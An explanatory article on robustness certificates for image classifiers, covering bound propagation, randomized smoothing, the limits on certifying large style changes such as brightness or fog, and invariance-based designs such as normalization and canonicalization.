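# Certifying that image classifiers withstand arbitrary changes of style

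## What a robustness certificate proves, and what counts as a change of style

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "zebra". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. They do well on photographs that resemble their training data, but they can fail on pictures that a person finds just as easy. The best-known failures are adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but that the classifier gets wrong. Tests cannot rule out such failures because they cover only the images someone thought to try. Researchers have therefore sought robustness certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same over an entire set of altered images.

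Proofs of this kind exist for small changes to pixel values. A change of style, such as fog, dusk, a different camera or a painter's brushwork, alters most of the pixels at once but leaves the object the same. The proofs available for such changes all have restrictions, which are easiest to understand by looking first at small pixel changes.

### The formal property

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. The correct label comes from a label oracle, which in practice means the agreement of human judges; the oracle may also answer "no label" when an image is too dark or too garbled to judge. The perturbation set S(x) holds the altered versions of x on which the classifier has to keep the correct label. The property is then

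f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

In most of the literature, S(x) contains every image within a fixed pixel distance ε of the original, and such a set is called norm-bounded. The usual distance is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. A standard benchmark value of ε is 36/255, or about 0.14, when colour values run from 0 to 1. This allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of the 255 brightness steps if nothing else changes, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image to change by about two thirds of a step each.

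The formula combines three claims. The first is that the classifier labels x correctly, which anyone can check against the test label. The second is that its answer is constant over S(x), which is what a certificate proves. If a classifier is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong in the neighbourhood, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks. The third is that the oracle gives the label y to every image in S(x). Nobody proves this; whoever chooses the set assumes it. The assumption is hard to dispute at a radius of 0.14, but for changes of style the conclusion depends on it much more.

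Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists, always for a stated perturbation set. It is a lower bound on the share that are both correctly labelled and robust, since a method may fail to certify an image that is in fact robust. A certificate can also be used after deployment, when someone may have altered an image before the classifier receives it. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Fischer, Baader and Vechev, points out that if the alteration is smaller than r, a certificate of radius r around the altered image proves that the original would get the same label, because the original lies within that radius.

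### Bound propagation

One way to prove the property is to push the whole set S(x) through the network at once, computing limits on the outputs layer by layer. A toy network shows how. Its "image" has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and each may vary by up to 0.1. (This is a norm-bounded set too, with distance measured as the largest single change.) The network has one layer with two neurons,

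h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU replaces a negative number by zero and leaves other numbers alone. The network returns label A if h₁ − h₂ is positive and label B otherwise. On the unaltered image the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the label is A.

We can now replace the pixel values with intervals. If x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4], their sum lies in [0.6, 1.0] and their difference in [0.0, 0.4]. ReLU changes neither interval, so h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this is positive, these few arithmetic steps prove that the label is A for all of the infinitely many images in the set.

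If the pixels can vary by 0.2 instead, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.4, 1.2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.6], which ReLU clips to [0, 0.6]. The lower limit for h₁ − h₂ is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the proof fails. The property still holds, because the true minimum over the set is 0.2. The calculated limit is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.3, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no single image has both values.

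This is the difference between soundness and completeness. A method is sound if it never certifies a classifier that fails somewhere in the set. Interval arithmetic is sound because its limits can be too wide but never too narrow. It is not complete, because a complete method certifies every case in which the property holds. Cutting the range of x₁ into four equal pieces and treating each separately fixes the toy example. The lower limit is then 0.1 on every piece, and the pieces together cover the whole set.

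Serious verifiers use the same method, called branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation. Linear bounds limit each neuron by simple functions of the inputs instead of by plain numbers, so they preserve part of the link between h₁ and h₂. Soundness matters so much in this field that the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Running out of time carries no penalty, but time is the main obstacle. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, describe it as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but complete verification of such networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, which limits the size of the networks that complete verifiers can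 handle.

A coarser version of the idea scales better. It assigns each layer one number, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these factors, L, bounds the stretch of the whole network, and any such bound is called a Lipschitz constant. If the highest score leads the runner-up by a margin M, no change with an L2 size below M/(√2·L) can alter the label. One run of the network gives M, so the certificate takes very little compute, but the radius is useful only if the designers have built the network to keep L small. For an ordinary network, the margin alone doesn't show robustness. In an example plotted by Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a small photograph, but this margin shrinks to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

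### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier g from the old one: g returns the label that f would give most often if one added random noise to the image. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value. The procedure, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe it, runs like this:

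1. Make a small batch of noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and take the most frequent label. Call it A.
2. Make a much larger batch, typically 10,000 to 100,000 copies, and count how often f returns A.
3. Convert the count into pA, a lower confidence bound on the true probability of A. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which holds with a chosen error probability. All other labels together have at most 1 − pA, so that number can serve as the upper bound pB for the runner-up.
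4. If pA is above one half, compute the certified radius. Otherwise give no certificate.

The radius, in L2 distance, is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. The difference is 4.653, so R = 0.25 × 4.653, or about 1.16.

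Intuitively, the formula holds because moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Whatever f is, this can shift Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most r/σ. In the example, label A's value starts at 2.326 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, while the runner-up's starts at −2.326 and can rise no faster, so they cannot meet before r = 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing therefore also gives a Lipschitz bound, which comes from the noise rather than the design of the layers.

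The number of copies limits the radius. Suppose that f returns A on every copy and that the error probability is 0.1%. With 1,000 copies the confidence bound is about 0.993, and for σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.23. With 100,000 copies it can reach 1.9. This is why certification takes so much computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, which is nearly two minutes per image. Many experiments therefore use a small sample. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 ImageNet images, and with so few, chance alone can shift a certified accuracy by up to about six percentage points in either direction.

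The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f recognises images under heavy noise, and a network trained only on clean photographs usually cannot. One remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Another is to put a denoiser in front of it, nowadays often a diffusion model, a generative network that makes images by removing noise step by step. However, the denoised image differs from the original, and the classifier may misclassify it as a result. To prevent this, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the denoiser's most damaging errors.

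Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds yield deterministic certificates. Smoothing yields probabilistic ones, which may be false if the random copies happen to overstate pA, though the error rate is chosen in advance. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even an error rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out wherever security is critical. The objection is mathematically fair, but programs that compute deterministic certificates can also make errors, because the theorems concern real numbers and the programs calculate with rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe a formal audit of a well-known Lipschitz certifier that found flaws an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the test images of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

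### Current results for small pixel changes

Hu and colleagues report the strongest recent deterministic figures. Their network keeps L at 1 by construction and has up to two billion parameters. CIFAR-10, in the table below, is a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Test set | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
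|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was trained with extra images from a diffusion model. A smaller version trained without them reached 73.2% at radius 36/255. The ImageNet rows come from two separately trained networks, one for each radius. At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2%.

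These are records for deterministic certificates only. Hu and colleagues do not compare their results with those of smoothing, for which Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new best on both test sets. Ordinary accuracy is also much lower. The uncertified classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* starts from gets 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images right, more than twice the clean accuracy of the Lipschitz network trained for radius 1. Radius 1 is still a small change, too. Spread evenly over an image of the common input size, 224 × 224 pixels, it again comes to about two thirds of a brightness step per colour value, far less than most changes of style involve.

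### Style and content

A style change alters an image's colour, texture, lighting, weather or rendering without changing its correct label. Content is whatever in the image determines that label. This definition relies only on the label oracle, so it doesn't specify how to produce a style change, but a proof needs an explicitly defined set S(x) of restyled versions of the image x.

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture. It uses the feature maps that each layer of an image network produces, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly some pattern occurs at each place in the image. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that the mean and variance of each map carry the style, while the arrangement of high and low values within it carries the rest. Style transfer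 subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by the standard deviation of the corresponding map from the style picture and adds that map's mean. For example, a map with the values 2 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the style picture's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the values become 9 and 11. The second place still shows more of the pattern than the first, but the overall level and contrast now match the style picture's. A decoder network then turns the altered maps back into an image.

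Under this definition, a style is a short list of numbers, two per map. Wu and colleagues search for harmful styles by multiplying the means and deviations by factors within a fixed range of 1 and looking for the factors that most disrupt the classifier's predictions. Changes of style can greatly reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 labelled only 7.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly after style transfer had repainted each in the manner of a randomly chosen painting.

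However, the two definitions sometimes conflict. When Wu and colleagues decoded their worst-case feature maps into images, some pictures had only changed hue, but a dog had lost the texture of its fur and a zebra had lost its stripes. The stripes count as style if style is defined by feature statistics. But people might well hesitate to label the animal a zebra without them, and if they withhold the label, the change was not one of style in the sense that a certificate needs.

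Whether a change of colour counts as a change of style depends on the task. If the hue of a green banana in a photograph is shifted to yellow, the correct label for a classifier that sorts fruit by species is still "banana", so the shift is a change of style. For a classifier that grades ripeness, the correct label changes from "unripe" to "ripe", so colour is content. A perturbation set that includes every hue from green to yellow therefore suits the species classifier but is wrong for the ripeness classifier, because proving that its answer stays constant over that set would prove that it ignores ripeness.

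## Why arbitrary style changes are harder to certify than small pixel changes

A norm-bounded set, or norm ball, has three properties that make certificates possible. It has an exact definition, so a few lines of arithmetic can determine whether an image belongs to it. If its radius ε is small, one can presume that every image in it has the same correct label. Its geometry is also simple, because the ball has the same shape around every image and a single number gives its size. Style changes that have not been restricted in advance lack all three properties.

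Style changes lack an exact definition, because only the label oracle o determines whether an alteration Δ is a change of style. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, write the condition as o(x + Δ) = o(x), but o is a panel of human judges, and no verifier can propagate bounds through it. Replacing the oracle with a formula, such as "add the same amount to every colour value", makes the set exact again, but the other two properties still cause trouble.

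### The size of a mild change in brightness

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to all of them makes the picture a little lighter, and for most photographs nobody would change the label. If no value reaches the ceiling of 1, the L2 size of this change is

√(150,528 × 0.1²) ≈ 38.8.

Randomized smoothing cannot certify a change nearly as large as the brightness change, because the number of noisy copies caps its radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give the cap as σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) for n copies and an error probability α. The radius reaches this cap only when all the copies receive the same label. With σ = 1, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the cap is about 3.8, a tenth of the brightness change. With σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of their ImageNet test images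 at a radius of 3.

Reaching a radius of 38.8 at σ = 1 would take an impractical amount of computation, because the number of copies that must all be classified the same way has about 330 digits. Adding more noise isn't a solution either, because the required radius needs a σ of about 10, which is ten times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could find the object under that much noise. Accuracy on unaltered images had already fallen from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Higher resolution doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, but if doubling the width and height allows σ to double, the radius and the size of the brightness change both double.

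A ball of radius 38.8 would also be the wrong set to certify, because it would include images of different objects. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an edit with an L2 size of 19. Turning a hermit crab into a strawberry took an edit of size 22. A ball large enough to include the lighter goldfinch therefore also includes the pineapple, and a certificate over that ball would prove that the classifier labels the pineapple a goldfinch.

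The harmless change differs from the harmful one in its direction. The uniformly lighter and darker versions of a photograph lie along a single line in a space of 150,528 dimensions, whereas a ball extends equally far in every direction. Gaussian smoothing cannot certify larger changes along that line than in other directions. Cohen and colleagues proved that if only the network's vote shares are known, the set that can be certified is exactly an L2 ball. For any change outside it, some network with the same vote shares would lead to a different answer.

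Bound propagation runs into a similar problem if it starts from a separate interval for each colour value. Intervals reaching 0.1 to either side contain every brightness change up to 0.1, but also every pattern of noise of that strength. The standard benchmark for CIFAR-10 allows each value to change by only 8/255, or 0.031. Even at that limit, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a record of 74% accuracy under attack, which was measured by testing, not proved. Certifying accurate answers over a set three times as wide looks hopeless.

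A certificate for brightness changes can be stated in units of brightness instead of pixel distance, but only because a formula with very few parameters describes those changes. Many styles have no such formula, and the sets of images they form can be awkwardly shaped. For example, averaging a woodcut and a watercolour of the same scene pixel by pixel produces a double exposure that belongs to neither style. A norm ball, by contrast, contains every average of its members, which is one reason it is so easy to reason about.

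### When two perturbation sets overlap

The presumption about labels fails more fundamentally when S(x₁) and S(x₂) overlap for two images x₁ and x₂ with different correct labels, y₁ and y₂. Let z be an image in both sets. If a classifier f is correct on all of S(x₁), then f(z) = y₁. If it is also correct on all of S(x₂), then f(z) = y₂. But f returns only one label for z, so no classifier can have correct certificates for both images. The proof holds for any f, so neither a better architecture nor more training data can remove this limit.

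Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive a minimum error rate that applies to any rule for assigning a perturbation set to each image. For example, a dataset might contain 100 pictures of birds and 100 of bicycles. As many birds as possible are each paired with a bicycle whose perturbation set overlaps the bird's, with no picture used twice. The classifier must make at least one error per pair, because it can give an image in both sets only one label. If there are 30 such pairs, its error rate under the worst alterations is at least 30 in 200, or 15%. For two equally common classes, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains this minimum. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives further bounds that depend only on how the classes are distributed and hold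 for every classifier.

Small norm balls around differently labelled images rarely overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four standard collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10's training set was 0.212 apart, while two balls of radius 0.031 can only meet if their centres are within 0.062 of each other. Differently labelled images in the other three collections were also far enough apart, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues then prove that if the classes themselves are separated in this way, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. It measures how far an image is from the nearest member of each class and returns the label of the closest class.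 Their theorem doesn't say how to train such a classifier.

Unlimited brightening can turn every image into the same white rectangle, so the perturbation set of every image contains that rectangle. This happens because colour values stop at 1 and a program that brightens an image has to clip anything higher, so adding 1 to every value makes the whole image white. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a small example of this kind, in which the sets of three classes meet at one point. The best possible classifier is right at that point with a probability of only one third. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all equally common, the probability would be 0.1%, the same as guessing. Unlimited darkening and arbitrarily thick fog have the same effect.

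Brightening should stop before the label is lost, since human judges would answer "no label" to a white rectangle, but the right limit depends on the picture. A black cat on a grey sofa remains recognisable under far more brightening than a polar bear on snow. A single limit for all pictures will be too loose for the bear or needlessly tight for the cat, and a separate limit for each picture has to come from the oracle. A perturbation set that held only images whose correct label was still y could never overlap with a set for another label, because no image has two correct labels. Any overlap therefore means that the formula for the set includes images it should exclude.

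The presumption sometimes fails for small pixel changes too. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network after an attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. This is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured at the same radius, because those were distances between existing photographs, whereas an attack makes new images.

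### Why a better distance is hard to find

By pixel distance, the pineapple is closer to the goldfinch than the lighter goldfinch is. Tramèr and colleagues define a property that would rule out such errors. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image without that label, and misaligned otherwise.

When the distance is misaligned, no radius works for every image. In the goldfinch example, a radius of 15 excludes the pineapple but also the lighter goldfinch, so the classifier may still fail on a harmless change. A radius of 39 includes the lighter goldfinch, but robustness then requires the wrong answer on the pineapple. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a related defect in image datasets, where an image can lie closer to one from another class than to those from its own.

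Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier (Lemma 4). Their short proof constructs each from the other.

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Keep one labelled reference picture for each class. To classify a new image, measure its distance to every reference picture and return the label of the nearest. If the new image shows a goldfinch, alignment guarantees that the goldfinch reference is closer than any picture of something else, so the answer is always right. For ImageNet, 1,000 reference pictures would be enough.
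2. Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

Certifying a classifier with a distance that fully matches human judgement would therefore require solving the classification problem first. Much the same is true of sets that aren't defined by a distance. A program that could decide, for any restyled goldfinch, whether it still counted as a goldfinch would already do the job of the classifier being certified.

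However, the lemma concerns a distance that is correct for every image. A certificate only requires that every image in S(x) has kept the label of x, so S(x) can leave out other images that have kept it. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out choosing a cautious set, such as brightness changes of up to 0.1 for photographs with normal exposure, and having people check samples from it. The drawback is a specification gap, the difference between the images a certificate covers and the images that occur in use. For example, a certificate for brightness guarantees nothing about the classifier's behaviour in fog.

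### A valid certificate over the wrong set

Tramèr and colleagues showed what happens when the set of allowed changes is too large. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and a network that earlier researchers had certified. Its certified accuracy was 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel.

A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between the digit and its background. At 0.5, every picture could become the same uniform grey, just as unlimited brightening makes everything white. Even at 0.4, the sets of allowed changes around some differently labelled digits overlap, because the closest such pair that Yang and colleagues found in the MNIST training data was 0.737 apart, less than twice 0.4.

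Tramèr and colleagues altered test digits within the certified limit to try to change which digit people saw. Their program found a training digit from another class, aligned it with the original by rotating, shifting or resizing it, and then made the original look as much like it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label. The program changed 37% of its digits, and the researcher changed 88%.

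The network kept giving the original answers. On the automated examples it matched the old test label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% (63% in the paper's detailed results). On the handmade examples it agreed with people on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The score was this low because the network kept its original answers while people gave 88% of those digits a different label. The proof still holds, since the network's answers did stay constant over the set. The mistake was to assume that the labels stayed constant too.

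In these pictures, which Tramèr and colleagues call invariance adversarial examples, the correct label changes but the classifier's answer does not. Jacobsen and colleagues had introduced the idea with a network that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. They combined the 1,000 class scores of one photograph with all the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. An ordinary ResNet-152 had the same weakness, although its scores matched only approximately.

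Robustness can make this problem worse. On automatically generated MNIST examples that changed people's answers within a perturbation limit of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while a classifier built to resist such changes agreed 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger perturbations, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, though presumably a poor one for handwriting in general.

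In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image is robust to every possible change of style but useless, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) observe in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They also describe a more plausible design, which turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the digit. This removes most variation in contrast. But if a faint stroke is all that distinguishes a 4 from a 1, and its pixels fall below the threshold, the network receives the same image for both digits.

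These experiments used MNIST, the simplest image collection in the field, and the hand-made set is small. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only collection on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations. They expect the same conflict in photographs, particularly those with small objects, which a modest L2 change can cover. The pineapple example supports this point, although it shows a flaw in the distance measure, not in any certified classifier.

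### Three readings of "arbitrary style"

Claims that a classifier withstands "arbitrary" changes of style can mean quite different things, and the obstacles above affect them differently.

On the narrowest reading, someone names a family of changes and the claim covers every setting of it. If T_θ(x) is the image x after a change with setting θ, and Θ is the permitted range of settings, the claim is

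f(T_θ(x)) = y for every θ in Θ.

One family of style changes is every brightness shift between −0.1 and 0.1. "Arbitrary" here means an adversary may pick the worst shift in that range. The family is precisely defined, so a proof is possible in principle, provided the range stops before labels change. The proof would not cover styles outside the family, however mild.

A statistical reading allows styles that nobody has listed one by one, as long as they come from a stated distribution D, such as the weather and cameras that a fleet of cars encounters. For a permitted failure rate δ, the claim is

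Pr(f(s(x)) = y) ≥ 1 − δ, where s is a random style from D.

Overlap matters less for a claim about the failure rate over randomly drawn styles. If one draw in a thousand produces a whiteout, whiteouts add at most 0.1 percentage points to that rate, whereas a single whiteout invalidates a claim about every setting. However, the failure-rate claim doesn't cover an adversary who searches for the rare failures, or styles drawn from a different distribution.

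Under the broadest, literal reading of "arbitrary", the classifier must be right on every restyled version of x that still has the label y, whether or not anyone has thought of the style. Lemma 4 applies here, since nobody can write down the set of these versions without something equivalent to a perfect classifier.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest to test an even broader kind of robustness. An unrestricted adversarial example is an image made to be misclassified, with no limit on pixel distance, whose correct label is still clear to people. It doesn't have to be a version of an existing photograph. In the contest, a classifier sorts pictures into birds and bicycles, and it may abstain when unsure. Attackers may submit any image. The classifier loses if, for example, it answers "bicycle" for an image that every human judge sees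 as a bird. It must also label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it can't abstain on everything. The main prize goes to the first classifier that survives for 90 days. Survival would be impressive evidence but not a proof, because attackers might later find a new kind of picture that fools the classifier.

### The objection from human vision

People recognise a goldfinch in fog, at dusk and in a woodcut without being given a list of styles. It seems to follow that a classifier could also withstand arbitrary changes of style, even in the broadest sense. Brown and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they choose birds and bicycles as a task on which people can reliably label any image.

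Part of that reliability comes from how the correct label is defined. It is whatever human judges agree on, and the contest leaves out pictures on which they disagree, so people as a group can hardly be wrong. Individuals can be, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small alterations fooled people who had only a short time to look. These were errors, because the same people could recover the right label when they had longer. Alterations designed against robust networks can mislead people even without a time limit. These are less clearly errors, because a change that leads most people to a new label after a careful look has arguably changed the correct label.

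Human vision shows that a system can cope with a vast range of unfamiliar styles, and nothing in this section proves that a network could not do equally well. But certification requires a proof of good performance, and nobody has such a proof for any human being. We trust people's eyesight because of long experience with it, which is evidence from testing. Even if a network agreed with human judges on every restyled image, certifying this would require a formal description of the right answers, and so far the only complete source of those answers is the judges themselves.

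## Classifiers built to ignore certain style changes

If a style change follows an exact formula, a designer can sometimes build a classifier that ignores it, and the proof then needs neither bounds nor random sampling. Take a family of changes t and a function c whose output is the same before and after any of them, so that c(t(x)) = c(x) for every t in the family and every image x. Put any network h behind c, and let f(x) = h(c(x)) be the classifier. Then

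f(t(x)) = h(c(t(x))) = h(c(x)) = f(x).

h receives the same input for x and t(x), so its size and irregularity don't matter. If the classifier labels x correctly, it also correctly labels every t(x) that keeps the label. Certified accuracy over a family of true style changes therefore equals ordinary accuracy. However, c may discard information that h needs, which would lower ordinary accuracy.

### Cancelling brightness and contrast

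The simplest useful c normalizes each image by its own statistics: it subtracts the mean of the pixel values and divides by their standard deviation. Three pixels with the values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.163, so they become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Multiplying the original values by 1.5 and adding 0.05 gives (0.35, 0.65, 0.95), a brighter picture with more contrast, and these pixels also normalize to (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In general, if every pixel value x becomes ax + b with a above 0, the mean m becomes am + b and the standard deviation s becomes as, so

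((ax + b) − (am + b)) / (as) = (x − m) / s.

The proof holds for any b and any positive a, so it covers the photograph lightened by 0.1, which was far beyond what randomized smoothing could certify. It excludes negative values of a because they produce a photographic negative, which normalizes to (1.22, 0, −1.22).

The formula fails for real images when pixel values reach the ends of the scale. Doubling the first image gives (0.4, 0.8, 1.2), and clipping the last value at 1 leaves (0.4, 0.8, 1). These pixels normalize to about (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07), so h receives a different input and the guarantee no longer applies. Rounding can cause the same problem. If a very dark copy of the image has a hundredth of the original values, a file with 256 brightness steps stores the first two pixels as the same number, and no later calculation can recover the difference. A norm-bounded certificate for h can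 sometimes cover these changes. In the clipping example, the normalized image moves by an L2 distance of 0.33, so a certificate with a larger radius would still apply.

Normalization also removes information that some tasks need. A sheet of white paper and a sheet of grey card that each fill the frame may look the same afterwards. Normalizing each colour channel separately removes the tint of a lamp, but it could also make a close-up of a green banana look like one of a yellow banana, in which case the ripeness classifier would fail.

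### Normalizing inside the network

Instance normalization applies the same arithmetic inside a network, separately to each feature map of each image. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced it in *Instance Normalization* (2016) for programs that repaint photographs, to remove the original picture's contrast. An experiment in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) suggests that it removes more than contrast. Instance normalization outperformed batch normalization, which uses the statistics of a whole batch of images, even when all the training pictures had the same contrast. The advantage was much smaller when they all had roughly the same style. This fits Wu and colleagues' view of style as feature statistics.

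Instance normalization provably removes any change that multiplies a feature map by a positive number and adds a constant. In the earlier example of style transfer, a map with the values 2 and 6 took on the values 9 and 11, and both versions normalize to −1 and 1. A certificate, however, has to cover changes to the image itself. Changing an image's brightness and contrast does multiply the maps in a first convolutional layer and add a constant, except near borders where the network pads the image with zeros. Fog and brushstrokes generally change the maps in more complicated ways. Even style transfer has no exact guarantee, because the classifier computes new maps from the repainted picture.

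The usual formula also adds a constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so it cancels brightness exactly but contrast only approximately. If ε is 0.00001 and the contrast of the three-pixel image falls to a hundredth of its original value, the outer values become ±0.56 instead of ±1.22.

The discarded statistics can also matter for the label. For example, the mean of a map that responds to stripes records how stripy the whole picture is, which helps in recognising zebras. *Two at Once* (2018) reports that differences in appearance show up mainly in the shallow half of a network, while content information is strongest in the deep layers but also present in the shallow ones. Its design therefore applies instance normalization only in shallow layers, and only to some of the maps. *Batch-Instance Normalization for Adaptively Style-Invariant Neural Networks* (2018) instead selectively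 keeps or removes style information. Both designs protect content but lose the exact guarantee, because the maps that skip instance normalization still carry brightness and contrast to later layers.

Whitening gives every map a variance of 1 and also removes the correlations between maps. If a style change mixes the maps by an invertible linear transformation, whitening undoes all of the mixing except for a rotation or reflection of the set of maps. An exact guarantee therefore also requires h to give the same output when the maps are rotated or reflected. Removing the correlations again loses information, since they record which patterns tend to occur together, which helps distinguish one texture from another.

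### Searching for a standard version

When no formula produces a standard version of an image, a program can search for one, a method called canonicalization. For example, shifting every hue by 120° moves an image's red values to green, green to blue and blue to red, so every image has three versions. Whichever version it receives, the program can generate all three, score each one and pass the version with the lowest score to the classifier. The classifier always receives the same version, so its answer cannot change. Any scoring function works, as long as there are no ties.

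The argument works because all three starting points lead to the same set of versions. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call this set the orbit of the image in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. Orbits require changes that form a group, meaning that they can be combined and undone. Fog does not qualify, because nobody can recover exactly what it has hidden. The program must also find the true minimum, which is easy with three candidates but generally intractable when the changes vary continuously.

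*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) takes the score from two large pretrained models: CLIP, which matches images with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. These models should give low scores to typical-looking pictures. The method raised CLIP's accuracy as a classifier by an average of 9.9% on images with shifted colours and 4.1% on images with altered contrast, with gains of nearly 15% and 12% for the largest changes. It did not surpass methods trained specifically to correct lighting. In a separate test on 2,000 pairs of street scenes rendered by day and by night, the CLIP score was lower for the daytime version 91% of the time.

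These gains were measured, and the proof doesn't fully apply to them. Singhal and colleagues note that the proof covers only invertible changes, and for continuous changes they use an approximate search that typically needs 50 to 100 evaluations. A program that turns a night photograph into a day one has to invent whatever the darkness hid, so the result may not match a real daytime photograph. Singhal and colleagues add that an invariant answer can still be wrong, because the chosen version may be unlike the images the classifier was trained on. They also leave open how a system could choose the type of change by itself, so someone has to choose it in advance.

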